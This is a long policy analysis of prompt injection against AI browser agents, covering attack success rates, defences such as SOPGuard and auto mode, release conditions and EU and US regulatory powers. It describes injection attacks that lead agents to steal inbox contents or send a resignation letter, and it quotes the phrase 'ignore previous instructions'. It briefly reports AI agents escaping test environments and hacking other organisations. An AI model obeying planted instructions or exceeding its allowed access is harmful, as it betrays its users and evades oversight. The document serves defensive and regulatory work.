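Anthropic's scale works poorly when the victim is the product's user. The attacker in the inbox story doesn't need help with hacking, because the agent already has access to the email. An assessor could reasonably give the attack no points for capability gain, and the assessment would stop at CJS-0 even though the user had lost her whole inbox. The four questions don't cover what the agent can reach, how many people use it, or whether a victim would notice.

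CVSS handles this case better because it counts the loss of confidential information. But *Beyond CVSS*, by Intigriti, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, lists deployment context as a challenge for scoring AI. The same injection may be harmless in a browser without access to accounts but ruinous in one connected to a bank. A scale for AI browsers would therefore need to rate what the agent can do as well as the attack.

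### Measures short of shutdown

A severity score is useful only if the maker has several possible responses. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early account of the options. It covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, but most of its measures would also suit a browser agent.

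- User restrictions block particular people, or limit access to an approved list.
- Frequency limits cap how many requests a user can make or how many actions a model can take in a given time. A cap on outgoing emails would limit how fast an attack could spread.
- Capability restrictions include filtering dangerous outputs and stopping a model from setting its own goals.
- Use restrictions keep the model out of high-stakes work, or limit the outside tools it can use. The inbox theft would fail if the agent could not send email.
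- Shutdown ranges from removing the model from the market to destroying it. One version keeps it offline until an independent review approves its return.

A maker can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company lets users make more requests per hour, and some of them build autonomous agents that carry out cyberattacks and a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for nearly everyone but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding new restrictions.

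In a second case, a company removes its service entirely because attackers are using a leaked model to invent jailbreaks faster than it can block them. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A useful test for any measure short of full removal is whether it would still work against an attacker who knows about it and tries to get around it.

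O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break products that other companies have built on a model and send their users to competitors. They recommend arranging substitutes before an emergency. They also note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. Withdrawing a product tends to do more harm the longer it has been available, so a maker with serious doubts should act on them early.

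Their measures work only while the company controls access to the model. For copies that others have downloaded, the restrictions are largely unenforceable.

### Objections

The numbers on both sides of this comparison are guesses. Estimates of the jobs lost to the drilling moratorium differed widely, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies find it challenging to set and evaluate thresholds for advanced cyber risks.

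But leaving the product on sale is also a choice, so refusing to estimate does not avoid the decision. The FDA's committees also have to judge how likely harm is without exact figures. A rough calculation can show which guess matters most. In the first example, the narrower measure is better than doing nothing whether the chance of compromise is 3% or 8%. If people disagree about how many users would switch, they have reason to measure that before withholding the product.

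Relying on average costs and benefits can also be unfair to people with unusual needs. Someone who cannot use a mouse might value a browser agent at $500 a year, and would gain from keeping it even at a 5% risk. A maker could let such users keep it after a clear warning, though they cannot consent on behalf of other people who might be harmed.

Another objection is that withholding slows learning, since some faults appear only in real use. O'Brien and colleagues agree that tests before release will miss some risks, partly because a released product meets other systems and unexpected kinds of misuse. A small group of users could provide some of this knowledge at much lower risk, especially if they agreed to let the maker examine their agents' actions. Public competitions can also find attacks without exposing anyone's inbox. And the maker learns less from a general release if victims do not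 notice thefts and so never report them.

Supporters of withholding argue that it gives makers a reason to fix the flaw. Suppose the browser in the first example has a million users and earns its maker $20 a year from each. Users lose $150 million a year, but the maker loses nothing unless users leave or sue. Withholding the browser would cost the maker $20 million a year, so the maker would have a strong reason to meet the release condition quickly.

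Some companies seem to need such a reason, judging by how they respond to reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, decide alone when to update safeguards, and do not guarantee any action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so outsiders with fewer contacts may have more trouble getting a response.

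Withholding a product encourages its maker to fix the flaw only if the maker can meet the condition for returning it to the market. A company that has to eliminate prompt injection completely may abandon the product instead of improving it. A company that expects to lose its product over a reported flaw also has a reason not to look for flaws or report them. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving makers that report their own flaws a short time to apply a measure narrower than withdrawal, and by acting faster against makers that hide flaws.

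## What counts as fixed when a flaw can be reduced but not removed?

A flaw that nobody can remove can count as fixed once attacks rarely succeed and do little damage when they do. Someone has to set both thresholds beforehand. Developers of AI browsers have cut attack success rates sharply since 2025, but a low rate in a test does not prove that new attacks will fail. Limits on what a tricked agent can do give firmer protection, so a good release condition would require both a low success rate and these limits.

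### Why there may be no cure

SQL injection, a database attack, has a complete fix. The fix keeps data separate from commands, so it also works against injection attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Even so, the fix spread slowly. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and that attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites relied on SQL databases without protecting them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

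Developers cannot apply this fix to language models. They can mark outside text as data, filter out suspicious phrases, or train a model to prioritize its user's instructions. These methods make attacks less likely to work, but none rules them out. David C is especially wary of filters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since attackers have endless ways to reword them.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker does not have. Programmers can normally repair such a program, but he argues that they should assume a language model will always be vulnerable to this trick. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place to use a language model.

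Two weeks later, in December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams, which are also unlikely ever to disappear. The comparison is reasonable, since banks stay open even though they can't eliminate fraud. But the same hidden text may work on every copy of an agent that reads it, whereas a con artist usually has to persuade victims one by one.

Both statements are expert forecasts, not proofs. OpenAI had a commercial reason to lower expectations, though the NCSC, which sells no AI browser, reached much the same view. If the forecasts are right, requiring a complete fix amounts to a permanent ban, so a regulator that wants AI browsers to return has to accept some successful attacks and specify how many.

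### How far the rates have fallen

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures for browser agents. It first offered its Claude for Chrome extension as a limited research preview in 2025. That November, it tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the preview's safeguards, and 1.4% with new safeguards.

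Anthropic then opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers and said the improvements had informed that decision. It also warned that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". Anthropic relied on its own test and published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether a 3% rate would have kept the extension in preview.

A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a browser test with 129 scenarios. Professional testers had ten attempts at an attack in each scenario. Anthropic tested each model alone and then with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode checks incoming text for planted instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

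These are the results for models that reasoned before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, auto mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 was far harder to trick than Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, but the safeguards made an even bigger difference. Nearly a third of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and only one succeeded with auto mode on. More capable models are not always safer, since Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8.

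The November and July figures do not form a single trend, because the two tests used different attacks and scenarios. Opus 4.5 alone had a rate of 8.0% in November, and the newer Opus 4.8 alone had 31.5% in July, but Opus 4.8 may not have been any easier to trick.

Other companies have published fewer figures that can be compared directly. OpenAI's December post on hardening Atlas describes its defences but gives no attack success rate. Its later system card for GPT-5.6 includes prompt injection results. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but those arriving through tools and outside content worked more often. An AI browser mainly faces the second kind. Microsoft uses several layers of defence, including spotlighting, which isolates untrusted text, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic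 Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports.

The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark that tests models from several developers in coding, using software tools and controlling a computer screen. It has no separate browser test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of beating Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance of beating the strongest model from another company. For most of the others, the chance was between 24% and 53%.

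### How to read an attack success rate

The success rate per attempt can be much lower than the rate per scenario. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, but attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios (8.5%) at least once. The gap grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer screen. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

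It also matters whether the attackers could adapt. In a fixed test, the tester tries a set list of attacks, and a model may resist all of them but fail against a new one. In an adaptive test, the attackers see what fails and revise it. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

Gray Swan's benchmark shows how quickly a fixed list can go out of date. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had added newer attacks and scenarios, and the chance was 4.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because the September test passed some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's products do. But a buyer relying on the July figure would have thought the model more than twice as resistant as it looked in September.

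A test described as "adaptive" may not use attacks adapted to the model being tested. Anthropic used the word for its browser test in July, but in September it explained that testers had developed its browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them on newer ones. If the July test used the same attacks, its zeros show that the newer models resisted attacks designed for an older one. Attackers who had studied Opus 5 with auto mode on might have done better.

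The safeguards in the test should match those the customer will have. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that the 0% rate applies only with auto mode on. The 3.7% rate does not describe ordinary use either, because it was measured without the check for planted instructions that Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always runs on incoming text. A Cowork user with auto mode off has only some of the safeguards, and Anthropic did not include that setup in its July browser test.

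Some features of these tests make the agent look more vulnerable than it would be in daily use. Anthropic chose scenarios where the agent was certain to see the attack, but real agents may never open the page that contains it. Real attackers also risk detection each time they try.

### What zero out of 129 can prove

The true success rate may be above zero even if an attacker fails in all 129 scenarios. If the attacker had a 2.3% chance of success in each scenario, independent of the others, the chance of no successes would be about 5% (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore rules out a true rate above roughly 2.3% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 1% or 2% could have produced the same result.

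Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by n. For 129 trials, that is about 2.3%.

The number of scenarios is a safer basis for the limit than the total of 1,290 attempts, which would lower it to about 0.23%. The ten attempts in one scenario are not independent, as the results for Opus 5 without safeguards show. If each attempt had separately had a 3.7% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 40 scenarios. They broke 11, and in those 11 roughly four attempts in ten worked. The agent had serious weaknesses in a few scenarios and resisted well in the rest.

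The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Testing more of the old attacks would not show how the agent responds to a new kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same applies to this test.

Even when the success rate is low, the risk also grows with the number of attacks. If each attack has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

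| Chance per attack | After 10 attacks | After 100 attacks | After 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Even if each attempt has only a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of getting through. If attempts succeed or fail together, as they did with Opus 5, an attacker who keeps repeating much the same trick has a lower chance, but a successful trick may work on many users' agents.

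### Limiting what a tricked agent can do

David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model's judgment, because the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions. He likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't send messages from the user's account, because the stranger can't. The rule would work however cleverly the email was written, but the agent could no longer answer a stranger's email by itself.

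OpenAI suggests a milder limit, advising Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access. A logged-out agent cannot open a user's inbox, but users have to remember to choose this mode.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to let an agent use several sites while controlling what information it carries between them. The researchers first measured the problem on imitation websites they had built. Ten kinds held private information, such as bank accounts and pharmacy records, and five kinds were places where it could leak, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The user asked the agent to do one task on a private page and then another on a page where an attacker had hidden instructions to post the private data. The researchers counted a failure only if the agent wrote exactly what the attacker wanted.

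All five browsers in the study failed often. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, even though the researchers wrote the attacks by hand and did not refine them automatically. BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, also leaked data without being attacked. When a private page appeared in a frame inside another site's page and the user asked for a summary in a text box on that page, the agent copied the private data every time.

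Filters that detect planted instructions did not solve the problem when Wang and colleagues tested five of them. One, WebSentinel, caught nearly all the malicious pages but also flagged 6% to 44% of harmless ones, depending on the kind of site. Another, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the malicious pages.

Their own defence, SOPGuard, extends the same-origin policy to the agent in four steps.

1. When the agent reads a page, the browser labels the text with the page's origin.
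2. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the browser gives it the labels of everything the agent drew on.
3. Before the agent enters text into a page, the browser compares the labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, the browser stops and asks the user to approve or refuse.

In the inbox story, the agent would have to enter the thief's address into the woman's email. It read that address on the thief's page, so the label would not match the email site, and the browser would ask her before continuing.

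The second step is the hardest. For each new piece of text, SOPGuard has the agent's own model identify which earlier text it used. If the browser instead gave the new text the labels of every page the agent had visited, it would keep interrupting harmless work. The researchers compared the models' choices with those of human annotators on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The two stronger models scored at least 0.955, even with text from ten sites.

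Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS cut the failure rate in the benchmark to zero, with or without an attacker. The agent completed about as many tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer.

Wang and colleagues then tested their own defence by hiding text that told the model to report that its words came only from the current page, which would give those words a matching label. In 100 test cases, attacks written by hand hardly raised the failure rate, and attacks that a program refined over many tries raised it slightly. SOPGuard therefore still relies on a model that attackers can confuse, though they now have to fool it twice. Weaker models also make more labelling mistakes, so the defence may not suit an agent that runs on a cheap model.

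The zero is also limited because SOPGuard counts a transfer as authorised once the user approves it, and the study did not examine how carefully people read the warnings. Someone who sees ten warnings a day about harmless transfers may approve a harmful one without reading the warning.

SOPGuard also can't stop an attack that stays within one site. In an example from OpenAI, an attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sends the user's boss a resignation letter. All the text comes from the email site and stays there, so the labels match. A separate rule requiring the agent to ask before sending any email would give the user a chance to stop the letter.

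These limits are easier to check than a model's behaviour, because an inspector can read the browser's code and confirm that it asks before sending every email. Nobody can confirm from a language model's weights that it will never follow a stranger's instructions.

### A release condition that someone could use

A release condition for AI browsers could combine such limits with a maximum attack success rate. The condition needs five parts. The figures in the table are only examples.

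| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The agent never sends private data to a new site without approval, and attackers break fewer than 1% of scenarios |
| Adaptive test | Skilled attackers who know the defences have two weeks and can revise their attacks |
| Independent tester | An outside laboratory runs the test and publishes its method |
| Expiry date | The pass lasts six months, or until the maker changes the model |
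| Rule for relapse | The maker disables the affected power within a day, and the laboratory retests before it returns |

The attack success rate that counts as fixed should depend on how many attacks users face. In the invented example from the previous section, an AI browser was worth leaving on sale if fewer than 2% of its users were compromised each year. If a typical user faces ten attacks a year, each attack can succeed at most about 0.2% of the time. If the user faces 100, the limit falls to about 0.02%.

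Very low attack success rates are difficult to prove. By the rule of three, a laboratory would need about 1,500 independent scenarios without a single failure to show that the rate is below 0.2%, and about 15,000 to show that it is below 0.02%. Anthropic's browser test had 129 scenarios. This is a practical reason to include firm limits on what the agent can do. If a successful attack can do little damage, the regulator can accept a higher rate, which a laboratory can test with a few hundred scenarios.

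The condition should also include a measure of whether the browser is still useful. Otherwise, its maker could pass the test with an agent that never leaks anything because it refuses every request.

An adaptive test needs a fixed limit on time or attempts, because attackers who can try forever will probably succeed. It should include human attackers, since Anthropic has found that they consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. The laboratory should also keep its scenarios secret, or makers could train their agents to pass only those scenarios.

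Makers may have better tools for attacking their own products than any outsider. OpenAI trained a model to attack Atlas by trial and error. The model tests a possible attack in a simulator, receives the agent's reasoning about it, and tries again before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outside users. A release condition could require the maker to give the laboratory the same access, so that the official test is no weaker than the maker's own.

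Independent testers make mistakes too. Gray Swan found that in some of its earlier tests of Claude models, runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason first. Anthropic disclosed the error in its September card and corrected the results. If a laboratory publishes its methods, others have a chance to find such errors before a regulator relies on the result.

The pass may have to expire in less than six months. In Anthropic's July report, an automated attacker broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios when Opus 5 had no extra safeguards. In September the figure was 27. The later test sometimes switched to the weaker Opus 4.8, which may explain part of the increase, but anyone attacking the product in September would have met the same switch. A change of model should end the pass early, because the browser results table shows how much the attack success rate can vary between models from one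 company.

The rule for relapse has to be consistent with the threshold. If the regulator accepts that attacks will succeed in up to 1% of scenarios, one published attack does not show that the browser no longer meets the threshold. Withholding it every time a researcher succeeded would again require perfection. The regulator could instead declare a relapse when the success rate in a retest is above the threshold, when the agent breaks one of its firm limits, or when criminals are using an attack on real users.

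Before the agent's powers are restored, the laboratory should retest it against variations on the attack as well as the original. Fable 5 returned with a filter that Anthropic had tuned to one reported technique, and Zenity got round a patch to Comet twice. Regulators could list the repairs the 737 MAX needed and check each aircraft for them, but an AI browser can have every required update and still fail against a reworded attack.

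## Who has the legal power to hold a category back?

No regulator in the European Union or the United States has a general power to withhold a category of AI product over a security flaw. Most powers let an authority act against only one product or company at a time, and some would not cover the theft in the inbox story because nobody was physically hurt. Legislatures can withhold a whole category, and the EU recently did this for AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Some American agencies could also cover a whole category by writing a rule, but that takes much longer than issuing an order.

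Perez compared 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to halt a system or service in only seven. None of the seven fully specifies when the product may return, so an authority that used one would have to set its own condition for release. The survey covers only rules written for AI. Authorities can also hold products back under general laws on products, trade and security, which are the source of nearly all the American powers.

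### One system at a time under the AI Act

*Article 79* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives national regulators a procedure for dealing with dangerous AI systems. The European Commission publishes the text on its help site, the AI Act Service Desk.

1. A market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale in one country, has sufficient reason to think that an AI system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights.
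2. It evaluates whether the system complies with the act.
3. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days.
4. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled there.
5. It notifies the Commission and the other EU countries. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the system too.

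The 15-day limit applies only to the company's response. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation in step 2, which could take much longer for a flaw as hard to measure as prompt injection.

An AI browser could meet the first condition, since privacy is a fundamental right in EU law. The third step is the obstacle, because the authority has to find that the browser breaks a rule. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and that an AI agent does not necessarily count as one. The classification depends largely on the maker's intended use. An agent sold to screen job applicants would be high-risk, but a general browser agent probably would not be, even though a user could ask it to sort the same CVs.

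Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that follows every rule and is still dangerous, but it too covers only high-risk systems. An ordinary browser agent could therefore be highly vulnerable to prompt injection, and an authority would still have no grounds for an order under either article. General EU product law also allows action against products that endanger users' health or safety, but the theft of a user's emails is hard to describe as a danger to health or safety.

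Even high-risk systems do not have to meet the act's security requirements yet. Those requirements address attacks by outsiders, among other risks, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a high-risk use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay leaves other duties in place, including most of the transparency rules. A browser maker could satisfy those rules without making its agent any harder to trick.

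### Who supervises which browser

The amending law also changed who makes the decision. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, lists 2 August 2026 as the start date.

The new arrangement splits AI browsers between supervisors. The AI Office would supervise Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini, because Anthropic and Google make both the agent and the model. Firefox's AI Mode ran on Anthropic's model in the Washington tests, so a national authority would normally supervise it. Two browsers with the same flaw could therefore face separate investigations, with different timetables and perhaps different results. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division of responsibility and may delay action.

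A national authority that suspects a product under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to investigate. The office has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't. Members of the public can also complain, using a tool described by the marketing news site PPC Land.

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its AI system and order it to comply with the AI Act. It can also use the general powers in EU market surveillance law, which include setting conditions that a product must meet before it goes on sale. This power is the closest the AI Act comes to a release condition. A company that ignores an order faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

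Before it formally finds a company in breach, the office must send the company its preliminary findings and respect its right to defend itself. The office must also publish the decision. These steps take time, but they would let outsiders judge the reasons, which they could not do with the unpublished American order against Fable 5.

### The Commission's power over models

A separate power covers the general-purpose models that AI products are built on. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall its model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission has been able to enforce these requests since 2 August 2026. According to Perez, the maximum fine for refusing is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

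The threshold for requesting a withdrawal is low. Under the same article, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, meaning roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The article doesn't set that condition for the more drastic request to withdraw the model. A company could still argue in court that a withdrawal was disproportionate.

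The Commission's power to request a model's withdrawal is better suited to a jailbreak of a model like Fable 5 than to a security flaw in AI browsers. Withdrawing a model would remove the safe products built on it along with the unsafe ones, and the Commission would have to make a separate request to each company. As a milder step, the Commission can accept a company's promise to reduce a systemic risk and make that promise binding.

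Many model developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to hold back or recall a model if they cannot determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company decides what is acceptable for its own model.

The Commission may soon use its new powers for the first time. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

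Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the act covers models that escape during testing, since it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts have doubted that the law extends that far. This question would not arise for a flaw in a browser already on sale. The investigations would therefore show how quickly the Commission can act, but not much about whether it could withhold a product over prompt injection.

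### A category that Europe did withhold

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban addresses abuse rather than a security flaw, but it shows that a legislature can define a category by what products do and still allow individual products a way to stay on sale.

The ban on offering these systems covers any system intended to make such images. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the law's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The company must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards, which would include many jailbreaks.

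A similar law could ban any agent that can read strangers' text, open private accounts and send data out, unless its maker had adequate safeguards against prompt injection. It would cover every maker at once without requiring a perfect defence.

A standard tied to the state of the art is also weak if every maker's safeguards are poor. The requirement to make harm "sufficiently" unlikely helps only if someone decides how unlikely that is, and the law gives no number or standard test. Regulators would have to set the threshold themselves, whereas a good release condition states it in advance.

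Legislation is also slow. The amending law took seven months from the Commission's proposal to final adoption, and the ban on these images began five months later. A new attack on AI browsers could do most of its damage in that time.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European law that best fits an insecure browser is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software. Most of it does not apply until 11 December 2027, when national authorities will gain the power to order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a product that presents a "significant cybersecurity risk".

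The act defines this as a risk that, judging by the product's technical characteristics, is highly likely to lead to an incident with severe effects. Those effects can include financial losses and disruption, so nobody has to be physically injured. Because the definition refers to technical characteristics, an authority could rely on demonstrations instead of waiting for victims. But it would still have to show that such an incident is highly likely, and the evidence so far suggests that few planted instructions on the open web are attempts at theft.

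The act also closes part of the gap in the AI Act. An authority will be able to act against a product that meets every requirement, whether or not it is high-risk AI, if it still poses a significant cybersecurity risk and threatens people's safety, fundamental rights or another public interest.

The act already lists browsers among "important" products, whose makers must either follow an approved security standard or have an outside body assess the product. It also requires products to go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, this would ban AI browsers from December 2027, because prompt injection is a known weakness that nobody can remove. But the act ties the requirement to each maker's risk assessment, so regulators could accept a weakness that the maker has reduced far enough, though they will need to specify how far that is.

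Orders under the act will normally concern one product. Authorities can also carry out coordinated "sweeps", checking a category of products at once. A sweep of AI browsers could show which ones share the flaw, but the authorities would still have to order remedies from each maker separately.

One part of the act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning about it. Nair (2026), in *Thursday’s CRA Deadline Forces AI Companies to Report Vulnerabilities*, puts the maximum fine for breaking the act's rules at €15 million or 2.5% of global turnover. The reports could supply some of the missing evidence about real attacks on browser agents, but they go to national security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the public may not see them.

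Nair argues that the law covers software bugs but not the ways agents go wrong, such as pursuing the wrong goal. That criticism is fair when an agent misbehaves without an attacker. It is weaker for prompt injection, in which an attacker exploits a weakness, because the act's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Companies may still disagree about whether they must report each successful injection or only new techniques.

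It is also unclear which hosted agents the act covers. The act covers a product's remote data processing if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer is responsible for the software. Perplexity's servers would probably count as part of its Comet browser, because users install Comet and its agent can't run without the servers. An agent that people use only through a website might not be a product under the act at all. If a browser sends pages to another company's model, an authority might struggle to treat the model as part of the browser, because the browser's maker did not develop the model and can't repair it.

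### What American agencies can do

The United States has no general power to recall AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, signed about a week before the order against Fable 5, told officials to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The executive order says that nothing in the section on this system authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models before release.

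According to Perez, the executive order also does not specify who may stop a model after its release. But it leaves other laws unchanged, so agencies can still use powers Congress gave them for other purposes.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which led the campaign against unsafe hoverboards, can go beyond recalls and ban a type of product by rule if no feasible safety standard would protect the public. But its governing law makes it a poor regulator of AI browsers for two reasons. The law covers "articles" sold to consumers, and it is unclear whether a downloaded program is one. The law also defines the risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury or serious or frequent illness, which would include faulty software that sets a hoverboard on fire but not the theft of an inbox. The commission's 2018 hearing on internet-connected products excluded privacy and data security.

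The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can deal with this kind of harm. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it

The second condition would give browser makers a defence, since a company that had clearly warned its users could argue that they were able to switch the agent off. That defence would be weaker for losses to friends whose messages were in a user's inbox, because those friends never saw the warning. The third condition requires much the same comparison of harm and benefit as any decision to withhold a product.

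The FTC has already kept one company from using an AI product. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in a settlement not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to prevent false matches that led staff to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting. The settlement did not stop other shops from using facial recognition.

To bind a whole industry, the FTC would have to write a trade rule, show that the unfair practice is widespread, and hold hearings where companies can object. An order against one company is quicker but has to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable security programme, because the order did not prohibit any specific practice. An order to "resist prompt injection" might fail for the same reason, though an order to ask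 users before sending any email would stand a better chance.

Other agencies have narrower jurisdictions. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can ban a type of medical device, but it could not use that power to ban an ordinary browser.

### The order to disconnect Ivanti

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order federal civilian agencies to deal with a serious threat to their computer systems. In January 2024, attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets staff connect to their employer's network remotely. CISA first told agencies to apply temporary protections. After attackers got around these, it ordered agencies on 31 January to disconnect Ivanti Connect Secure and a related product by the end of 2 February.

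The order allowed an agency to reconnect a device only after resetting it, installing a version with the flaws repaired, and replacing passwords and security certificates that attackers might have stolen. Each agency carried out these steps itself and reported to CISA, and no independent laboratory had to approve the result.

The order covered one company's products, but the law does not limit CISA to one company. CISA could tell agencies to remove every AI browser from their systems, which would make Gartner's advice binding on much of the federal government. It cannot give such orders to private companies, the public or the military, although losing federal customers might persuade some makers to improve their products.

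### Export controls

The government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a power designed to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The order therefore also affected people in the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm warns that other companies may have to check foreign staff who use a restricted model indirectly, for instance through a sales or coding tool.

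The legal basis of the order remains disputed. Perez notes that the government never published the order or stated which law authorised it, and that Executive Order 14,409 did not supply the authority. A hosted model stays on the company's computers and users receive only its answers, so it is not obvious that opening an account for a foreign customer exports anything.

A company might find it hard to get a court to settle the question. The drilling companies in Hornbeck used the general law on federal agencies to argue successfully that the drilling moratorium was arbitrary, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from that kind of review. A company could still claim that the government had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

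Export controls can also apply to a whole category of AI product. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule identified these models mainly by the computing power used to train them, regardless of who made them. In May, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would drop the rule.

This power does not suit AI browsers. It protects national security by limiting foreign access, but prompt injection threatens the browser's users, including Americans.

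### Bills in Congress

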